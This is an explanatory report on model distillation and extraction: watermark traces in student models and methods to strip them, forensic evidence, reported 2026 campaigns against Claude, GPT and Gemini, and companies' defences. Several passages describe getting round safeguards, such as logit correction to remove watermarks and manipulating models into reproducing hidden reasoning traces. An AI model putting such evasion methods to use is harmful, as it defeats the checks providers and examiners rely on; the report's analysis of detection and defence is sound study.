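G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a *z* of 30 / √50, or 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by chance.

A student model trained on watermarked text can learn to favour the tokens the watermark favours. Sander and colleagues called this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues cite earlier results in which the trace was so strong that chance would produce it less than once in 10³⁰ tries, even though the testers didn't know which texts the student had trained on.

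The trace in a student can be much weaker than the watermark in the text, so the test needs more of the student's writing. If 51% of a student's tokens are green instead of 50%, *z* over T tokens is 0.02 × √T, which is 2 for 10,000 tokens and 20 for a million.

Pan and colleagues measured how the trace depends on the number of preceding tokens the secret function uses. They generated 200,000 questions and answers with a watermarked 9-billion-parameter teacher, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama student on them and examined the student's text in samples of a million tokens. They tested the green list and SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark already used in Gemini. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and picks one through a knockout tournament decided by secret scores. The table gives p-values, the probability that unwatermarked text would show at least as strong a watermark signal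 as the student's text.

| Preceding tokens used | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

With a single fixed green list, every sentence the student trains on reflects the same preference. When the list depends on the three preceding tokens, most of the combinations in the student's writing are rare or absent in its training data, so it has little chance to learn the lists that go with them. But if the owner makes the rule simple enough for a student to learn, an attacker can also work it out more easily.

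The very small p-values shouldn't be taken literally, because they rely on a formula for what unmarked text looks like. For one version of SynthID-Text, the median p-value for a student without the watermark should have stayed near 0.5, but it was 0.967 on samples of 1,000 tokens and 0.999 on samples of 3,000. This error made false accusations less likely, but with a different secret key it might have made them more likely. Examiners should therefore run the test on unmarked models too, as with image triggers.

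### Removing the trace from a student

Pan and colleagues also tested three ways to get rid of the trace. An attacker can paraphrase the teacher's text before training, or estimate the watermark's rule and paraphrase in a way that avoids the favoured tokens. The third method leaves the training data alone and corrects the student's logits as it writes:

new logit = old logit − δ′ × estimated preference for the token

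The attacker estimates the preferences by comparing the student's predictions before and after training and averaging the changes over many passages that end in the same tokens. The effects of learning the subject vary from passage to passage and tend to cancel out, while the watermark's effect stays the same.

These results are for a green list that uses one preceding token, with samples of 30,000 tokens. MT-Bench tests open-ended answers and is scored out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 on it before training.

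| Method | p-value | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Paraphrase that avoids favoured tokens | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Correction as the student writes | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Ordinary paraphrasing left clear evidence, and targeted paraphrasing removed most of the student's gain. The correction kept the full gain, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the watermark thoroughly. For this green list, however, their own figures suggest that a weak trace remains, because the p-value fell from 0.099 to 0.034 and 0.012 as the samples grew from 10,000 to 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. If that trend continued, *z* would reach about 13 at a million tokens. Some of the trend could be bias in the test, since the unmarked student's p-value also drifted slightly, but an examiner who collected enough text might well find the watermark.

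Another weakness of the correction is that it changes the student's output but leaves the trace in its weights. An attacker who released the weights would expose the trace to anyone who ran the model without the correction.

Attackers may also weaken the trace without intending to. When Pan and colleagues mixed equal amounts of text from two teachers, one watermarked with a green list and the other with SynthID-Text, the p-value for the green list rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸, and that for SynthID-Text from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. With more teachers, each using its own random key, the traces became harder to detect while the student performed just as well.

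None of this shows that watermarks deter distillation, because the experiments measured detection and removal, not whether attackers would change their plans. They also covered just one teacher and two fairly small students. Students trained on marked text improved greatly, so a watermark doesn't protect the teacher's abilities the way output perturbation is meant to. It can deter only attackers who expect someone to test their model and act on the result.

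### What an outside examiner would need

A court or independent examiner would first need to know that the owner didn't shape the evidence to fit the suspect model. For that, the owner needs to have made a dated commitment to the triggers or secret key, the scoring method and the threshold. The examiner should then run the test, because an owner could run it repeatedly and report only the best result.

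Some tests need only access to the suspect's public service. They can be run without the suspect's knowledge, so the suspect can't swap in a different model. But the service might limit queries, filter unusual inputs or correct for a text watermark as the model writes. With the weights, an examiner could bypass all three and measure margins directly. Maini and colleagues designed one version of dataset inference for this situation, in which both sides give a neutral party access to their models. The examiner would need to confirm that the weights are the ones the service used, for example by comparing answers to the same inputs.

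The comparison set may be the hardest part to get right. It should contain models that an honest competitor might have built from similar data and the same public pre-trained network, with similar accuracy. If the set contains only weak or very different models, any good competing model will look stolen. For large language models, nobody can afford to train 99 independent models, so an examiner would have to rely on the few that other companies have released. Some of those may themselves have learned from the owner's model.

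Training records could be more convincing than any of these tests. Saved queries and answers in the suspect's training data would be direct evidence of copying, while a complete record of independent training would support the defence. Jia and colleagues proposed a formal version, *proof of learning*, in which a developer saves the model at many points during training and the data used between those points, so that a judge can repeat the steps. Liu and colleagues report that other researchers have since forged such records with less computation than real training requires, so an examiner would have to check them against other evidence, such as computing bills.

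Even a sound match shows only where some of the suspect's training data came from. A company's model could pick up a text watermark from web pages that contain chatbot answers, even if the company never queried the chatbot. Dataset inference has a similar limit, because two models trained on the same public data would both appear to have learned from it. To show extraction, the owner would also need evidence that the suspect, or someone acting for them, had collected answers from the owner's model.

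## What attacks on deployed systems look like and how companies respond

AI companies that accuse competitors of copying their models rely mainly on their own logs, which can show who collected a model's answers but not what another model learned from them. Since February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have described extraction campaigns against their language models, and US security agencies have made similar accusations.

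### The campaigns reported in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running campaigns to copy its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the queries sought | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata traced to particular researchers |
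| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 responses from its own R1 that it had used to train small models. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how long the answers were or how useful they were for training.

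Anthropic says DeepSeek used some of the queries to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student learns from the grades which of its own attempts to repeat, so it can improve without seeing any of the teacher's solutions. Altering the teacher's reasoning traces wouldn't prevent this. A text watermark wouldn't help much either, since a grade can be a single number.

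Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That speed suggests the campaign was part of an active training programme, though a reseller whose customers wanted the newest model might also have switched that quickly.

The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a memo that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The memo was also a piece of lobbying. It covered China's construction of power plants and ChatGPT's growth, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

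Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models. The company called this theft of intellectual property and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. That campaign was less than 1% the size of the one Anthropic attributed to MiniMax.

### Attempts to recover hidden reasoning

Later reports focus on the reasoning traces that companies hide from customers. A service can send the customer's software an encrypted copy of the trace, which the customer can't read. The software returns the copy with the next request, so the model can continue where it left off without the provider having to store the trace.

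OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to get at these encrypted reasoning traces that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning rather than breaking the encryption. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, with peaks on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It counted attempts and didn't say how many succeeded.

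Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Distillation is one of seven kinds of misuse in the report, and the only one in which Anthropic found a case involving its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. According to Tom's Hardware, the report describes Moonshot relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. Anthropic also says Moonshot recovered full reasoning traces by reusing saved material in new conversations.

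A campaign can spread its queries thinly across many accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account in the February disclosure, 56 in the ten-day period and four in the campaign against OpenAI. Under Khilar's formula for the evidence against one account, the average query would have to stand out by 0.19, 0.67 and 2.5 respectively for each account to reach five standard deviations. OpenAI could still recognise the 16,000 requests because they shared an extraction pattern. Relayed customer requests are harder to spot from their content because the questions may be ordinary.

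### How strong is the evidence about who did it?

Anthropic says it attributed all three February campaigns with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Several independent signs pointing to the same laboratory would be good evidence, since payment details and staff profiles are unlikely to both match it by chance. But Anthropic published descriptions of the evidence, not the logs, so outsiders can't check how independent the signs are or how many accounts each one covers.

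It's also harder to show what the queries were for than who sent them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so anyone there who uses it is probably breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who uses Claude to write software would leave traces of the laboratory in the logs and send the kind of coding requests listed in the table. Anthropic argues that the volume, repetition and narrow focus of the requests were unlike normal use. This is persuasive for 13 million exchanges, but less so for the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek, which a few hundred heavy users might produce.

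Resellers also make the count less certain. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic must have separated the two to attribute a number of exchanges to one developer, and any error in that step would change the totals.

OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot is weaker. The company said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the July campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the operators it had seen were working together, and it didn't say how many of the 4,000 users had links to Moonshot.

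None of these records shows how much a particular model gained from extraction. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but its February post gives no measurement of this, such as a comparison between models trained with and without Claude's answers. It also doesn't report any test of the finished models for a watermark or for mistakes they share with Claude. Such tests have their own problems, but outsiders could run them, because many Chinese developers release their models' weights.

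### Replies and objections

Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not accuse Moonshot of copying OpenAI's models and said it was "too early" to judge. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claim that Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. The Chinese government has rejected the accusations generally. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI.

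A company could truthfully deny that its model was "created from" distillation even if it had used some of another model's answers. Almost every developer now trains partly on text written by models, which is why Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls modern distillation a form of synthetic data. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) similarly described distillation as prompting one model to produce training data for another, and said that finding or creating good training data is a major part of AI research. Developers outside China use the practice too. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to produce early training data for its Inkling model.

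That makes it hard to say where ordinary practice ends, a problem Fortune (2026) raised about Anthropic's February accusations. The fraudulent accounts are the clearest difference between these campaigns and ordinary use of synthetic data. Without them, the accusation would be that a customer used answers it had paid for in a way the seller forbade.

Critics also point out that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work, including pirated books and articles taken from the web. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. The criticism weakens the companies' moral position but has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened.

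The companies' interests matter more when weighing the evidence. Anthropic used the February post to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, which would also hinder its competitors. It reasoned that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more independent than they are, and that distilling at scale takes advanced chips anyway. The same facts could also support the view that the controls achieve less than their supporters hoped, because copying lets a laboratory reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. Deciding between these arguments would require knowing how much computing power distillation saves, which the disclosures don't establish.

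### How companies defend their models

The defences fall into a few broad groups, and companies use them together.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit where a hidden reasoning trace can be used. OpenAI ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the service drops the reasoning that came after it. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes similar limits at Anthropic. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read traces from newer ones, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

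**Classifiers** are separate models that check requests for extraction attempts or answers for leaked reasoning. Anthropic trained two and had internal and external teams try to get past them. OpenAI checks the text that its models send to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the final answer. It can also hold back an answer partway through if the text seems to expose a reasoning trace.

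Anthropic links accounts by comparing their wording, payment methods and timing. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign started. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO. These counts are a better measure of effort than of success, since a proxy network can replace banned accounts and one operator may hold thousands of them. Anthropic has also made it harder to open accounts under its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most.

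An operator banned by one company can move to another, so the companies share signs of known campaigns, such as network addresses. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes a partnership between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI also sent its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. The Forum says it wants to raise awareness of the problem without discouraging authorised distillation. Sharing also means that a customer wrongly flagged by one provider might lose access to several.

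Anthropic said in February that it was also developing ways to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. This is the aim of output perturbation, and research on small models suggests that it's hard to achieve against an adaptive attacker. Anthropic didn't say which methods it was considering or give any results.

### What Anthropic's 90 to 99% measures

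On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* said that "early evidence" suggested the company's new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The summary at the top of the page calls this a reduction in "the rate of distillation", which is broader than what Anthropic measured. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which has fallen by a factor of 10 to 100.

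If distillers previously extracted 100 million reasoning tokens a week, a 90% fall would leave 10 million and a 99% fall would leave one million, so the range is wide. Anthropic counts only what happens on its own platform, so the figure doesn't cover distillers who moved to another provider. It also doesn't cover training on ordinary answers, and OpenAI found in its own experiment that a student model could learn a good deal from answers and summaries without the exact traces.

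A company can count only the extraction it recognises in live traffic, which is presumably why Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, calls it "suspected" extraction. Suppose Anthropic used to detect all 100 million extracted tokens, and the true number then fell to 30 million, but attackers learned to disguise two-thirds of those. Anthropic would count 10 million and report a 90% fall when the real fall was 70%. Nothing suggests this happened, but attackers adapt to defences, so missed extraction could plausibly grow as counted extraction falls.

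KultureGeek notes that the results come from Anthropic's own measurements, not an independent audit. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

### What OpenAI's fall from 54.0% to 0.2% measures

In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often automated attackers could recover the reasoning behind an earlier request, measured in a laboratory test rather than on real traffic. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. They adapted to the system's responses, and OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI used six different attacking models.

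A second test tried to recover reasoning from the current request. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, a factor of 25, compared with a factor of 270 in the first test. A real attacker would choose whichever method works best, which was the first method before the change, at 54.0%, and is now the second, at 0.9%. If both give equally useful traces, the attacker's best success rate has fallen by a factor of 60.

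A low success rate offers less protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.2%, the chance would be about 18%. The calculation doesn't apply if one "attack" in OpenAI's test already included many attempts, or if the same defence blocks every attempt for the same reason. The provider may also ban the account long before the hundredth try, which a test of the model's safeguards alone wouldn't measure.

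The systems compared differ in both model and safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI told customers it was adding some of the improvements to the older GPT-6 Astra. Testing that version would help separate their effects.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages can't be compared directly. Anthropic counted tokens taken by real distillers, whose number and methods can change from month to month. OpenAI measured success in a controlled test, which keeps the attackers the same but includes only those OpenAI thought to build. Neither company measured the accuracy of a copy trained on the outputs that distillers can still collect, although most research papers judge a defence that way. Both companies have a commercial reason to report good results.

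### What honest customers pay

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. The charge is meant to make repeated extraction attempts expensive, but customers whose innocent requests are blocked also pay it. Anthropic applies the charge where it believes the filter's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a customer whose software sends 10,000 ordinary requests a day could have up to ten of them blocked. As with other detectors, the false positives would probably be concentrated among customers with unusual work.

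The restrictions on changing earlier parts of a conversation also forced some developers to rewrite legitimate software that made such changes, for instance to remove material that was no longer relevant. The restrictions apply to accounts opened since 31 August that use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it also turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic to stop the campaigns.

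The most general complaint, made by O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, is about oversight. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model works through a long task on its own. The trace often shows the first sign that something is going wrong, and someone who sees it early can stop the model before it does damage. But OpenAI already hid the exact traces before November, and the new measures mainly close leaks, so the objection is stronger against the original decision to hide them. A provider could respond by giving full traces to vetted customers, but the traces could then leak from any of those customers.

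### Logs that somebody else collected

A developer can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. People also share such conversations for free, and Gudibande and colleagues used them for much of their 2023 training set.

Query monitoring can't detect this kind of copying, because the queries come from real customers asking what they want to know. Linking accounts doesn't help either, since the sellers may have no connection with each other until the conversations are over. Defences that limit what every customer receives, such as hiding the trace, still work on these logs. So does a text watermark, although it can't show how the developer obtained the text.

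A developer who buys logs gets whatever questions customers asked and can't send thousands of variations on one coding task, as an extraction campaign can. That might be an advantage for a developer who wants a broad range of realistic requests. No public estimate exists of how much distillation relies on purchased logs, so a fall in extraction on a company's own platform could partly reflect a move to this source.

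### Papers compared with practice

Research papers and company reports describe rather different attacks:

| | Published experiments | Reported campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Mostly small image classifiers and open language models | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Queries | Mostly under 50,000 for image classifiers, and 100 to 10,000 in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues | From 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning to over 13 million exchanges |
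| Accounts | Usually one | From about 4,000 to 24,000 where companies gave a number |
| Goal | Match the target's accuracy or its answers | Improve particular skills, recover reasoning, or obtain grades and practice tasks |
| Measure of defence | The copy's accuracy, compared with the harm to customers | Reasoning tokens extracted, success rate of attacks, accounts banned |

The number of queries is the most surprising difference, because Oliynyk and colleagues doubted that attacks that need millions of queries were practical against online services. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind research on six kinds of attack, including model stealing. They found that all six threats could arise in practice, but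 that researchers often assume the attacker has information that real attackers seldom have.

The campaigns suggest that a query limit on each account does little against an organisation that can get thousands of accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account, 24,000 accounts could send 24 million queries. The limit still hinders a lone attacker, and probably anyone copying a specialised classifier from a small company that knows all its customers. The survey by Grosse and colleagues predates the language-model campaigns and covers ordinary industrial uses of AI, so its findings apply better to the small company's situation.

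Papers also tend to treat the defence as a single change to the model's answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) sorts defences for language models into output perturbation, data poisoning and information throttling, and tests nine versions of them with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a smaller Qwen student. All of these act on the text that a student would learn from. Companies also rely heavily on account bans, identity checks and fees for blocked requests, which don't change that text and whose effects can't be measured in a laboratory experiment with one attacker and one account.

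### Why outsiders can seldom check

Outside researchers sometimes test live services. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026, in which researchers got weaker models to reveal the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers told the companies, and that the same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the report. In a similar case, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

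Both studies looked for a specific flaw, which a small team can show with a modest number of queries. Testing a company's defences against a whole campaign is much harder. Researchers would have to pay for millions of queries and open many accounts under false identities, which would break the terms of service and look just like the behaviour the companies ban. Even if the company gave permission, the people running its defences would know a test was coming unless the agreement was kept from them.

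An outsider also sees too little to interpret the result. If the service closes an account, the researcher can't tell whether a classifier, a payment check or a tip from another company was responsible. Researchers would need records of honest customers to calculate the false positive rate, but the provider can't publish those without exposing the customers' conversations. To measure how much a defence weakens a copied model, they would also need to train a second copy on unprotected answers, which only the provider can supply.

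Repeating a test is difficult too. Companies replace models every few months and change their safeguards without notice, so a second team that gets a different result may be unable to tell whether the first team was wrong or the service has changed. Experiments on open models, like Jiang's, avoid all these obstacles but leave out the accounts, customers and investigators that a real defence depends on.

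### Contract, trade secrets and copyright

In the quoted part of its February accusation, Anthropic said that the laboratories had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. Fortune described the accusation more broadly, as one of violating corporate law. Breach of contract is the most direct legal claim, because customers agree to the terms when they open an account. It is weaker against someone who buys logs from a customer and never agreed to the terms. The model's owner also has to enforce a judgment, perhaps against a company abroad, and show what the breach cost. If a different teacher model would have helped the student model almost as much, the loss caused by copying this one could be hard to prove.

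Trade secret law bars people from using improper means to obtain information that a company keeps secret. Under US federal law, reverse engineering isn't improper in itself, but misrepresentation is, so the fake accounts could matter as much as the copying. A model's owner would probably have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning than over ordinary answers, which it sells to anyone who pays. But copying ordinary answers in bulk might still be illegal. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court considered a competitor that had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking enough of the quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A language model differs from a database, so it's unclear whether a court would treat distillation the same way.

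Copyright seems the least promising route in the United States. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author, so text written entirely by a model probably isn't protected by copyright. Copyright in the model's code or weights, if a court recognised it, wouldn't help much either, because a student model learns its own weights in training instead of copying them. A developer that sued over its outputs would also risk undermining its own argument in other cases that training on copyrighted text is fair use.

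### What governments have done

The US government has mostly issued warnings so far. The White House published a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026, around the time of Toner's Senate testimony. CNAS treats distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers could close the gap with American ones, along with industrial espionage and getting more computing power. The three need different responses. Chip controls and network security have long-established rules and agencies, whereas distillation uses a service that companies want to sell as widely as possible.

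On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They said distillation is a legitimate technique in itself.

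SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far. The advisory makes the companies' claims more credible, because the agencies can draw on intelligence that the companies don't have. How much more credible depends on whether the agencies used that intelligence or mainly repeated what the companies had told them. The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese developers' strategy, which is a stronger claim than the companies' logs can support.
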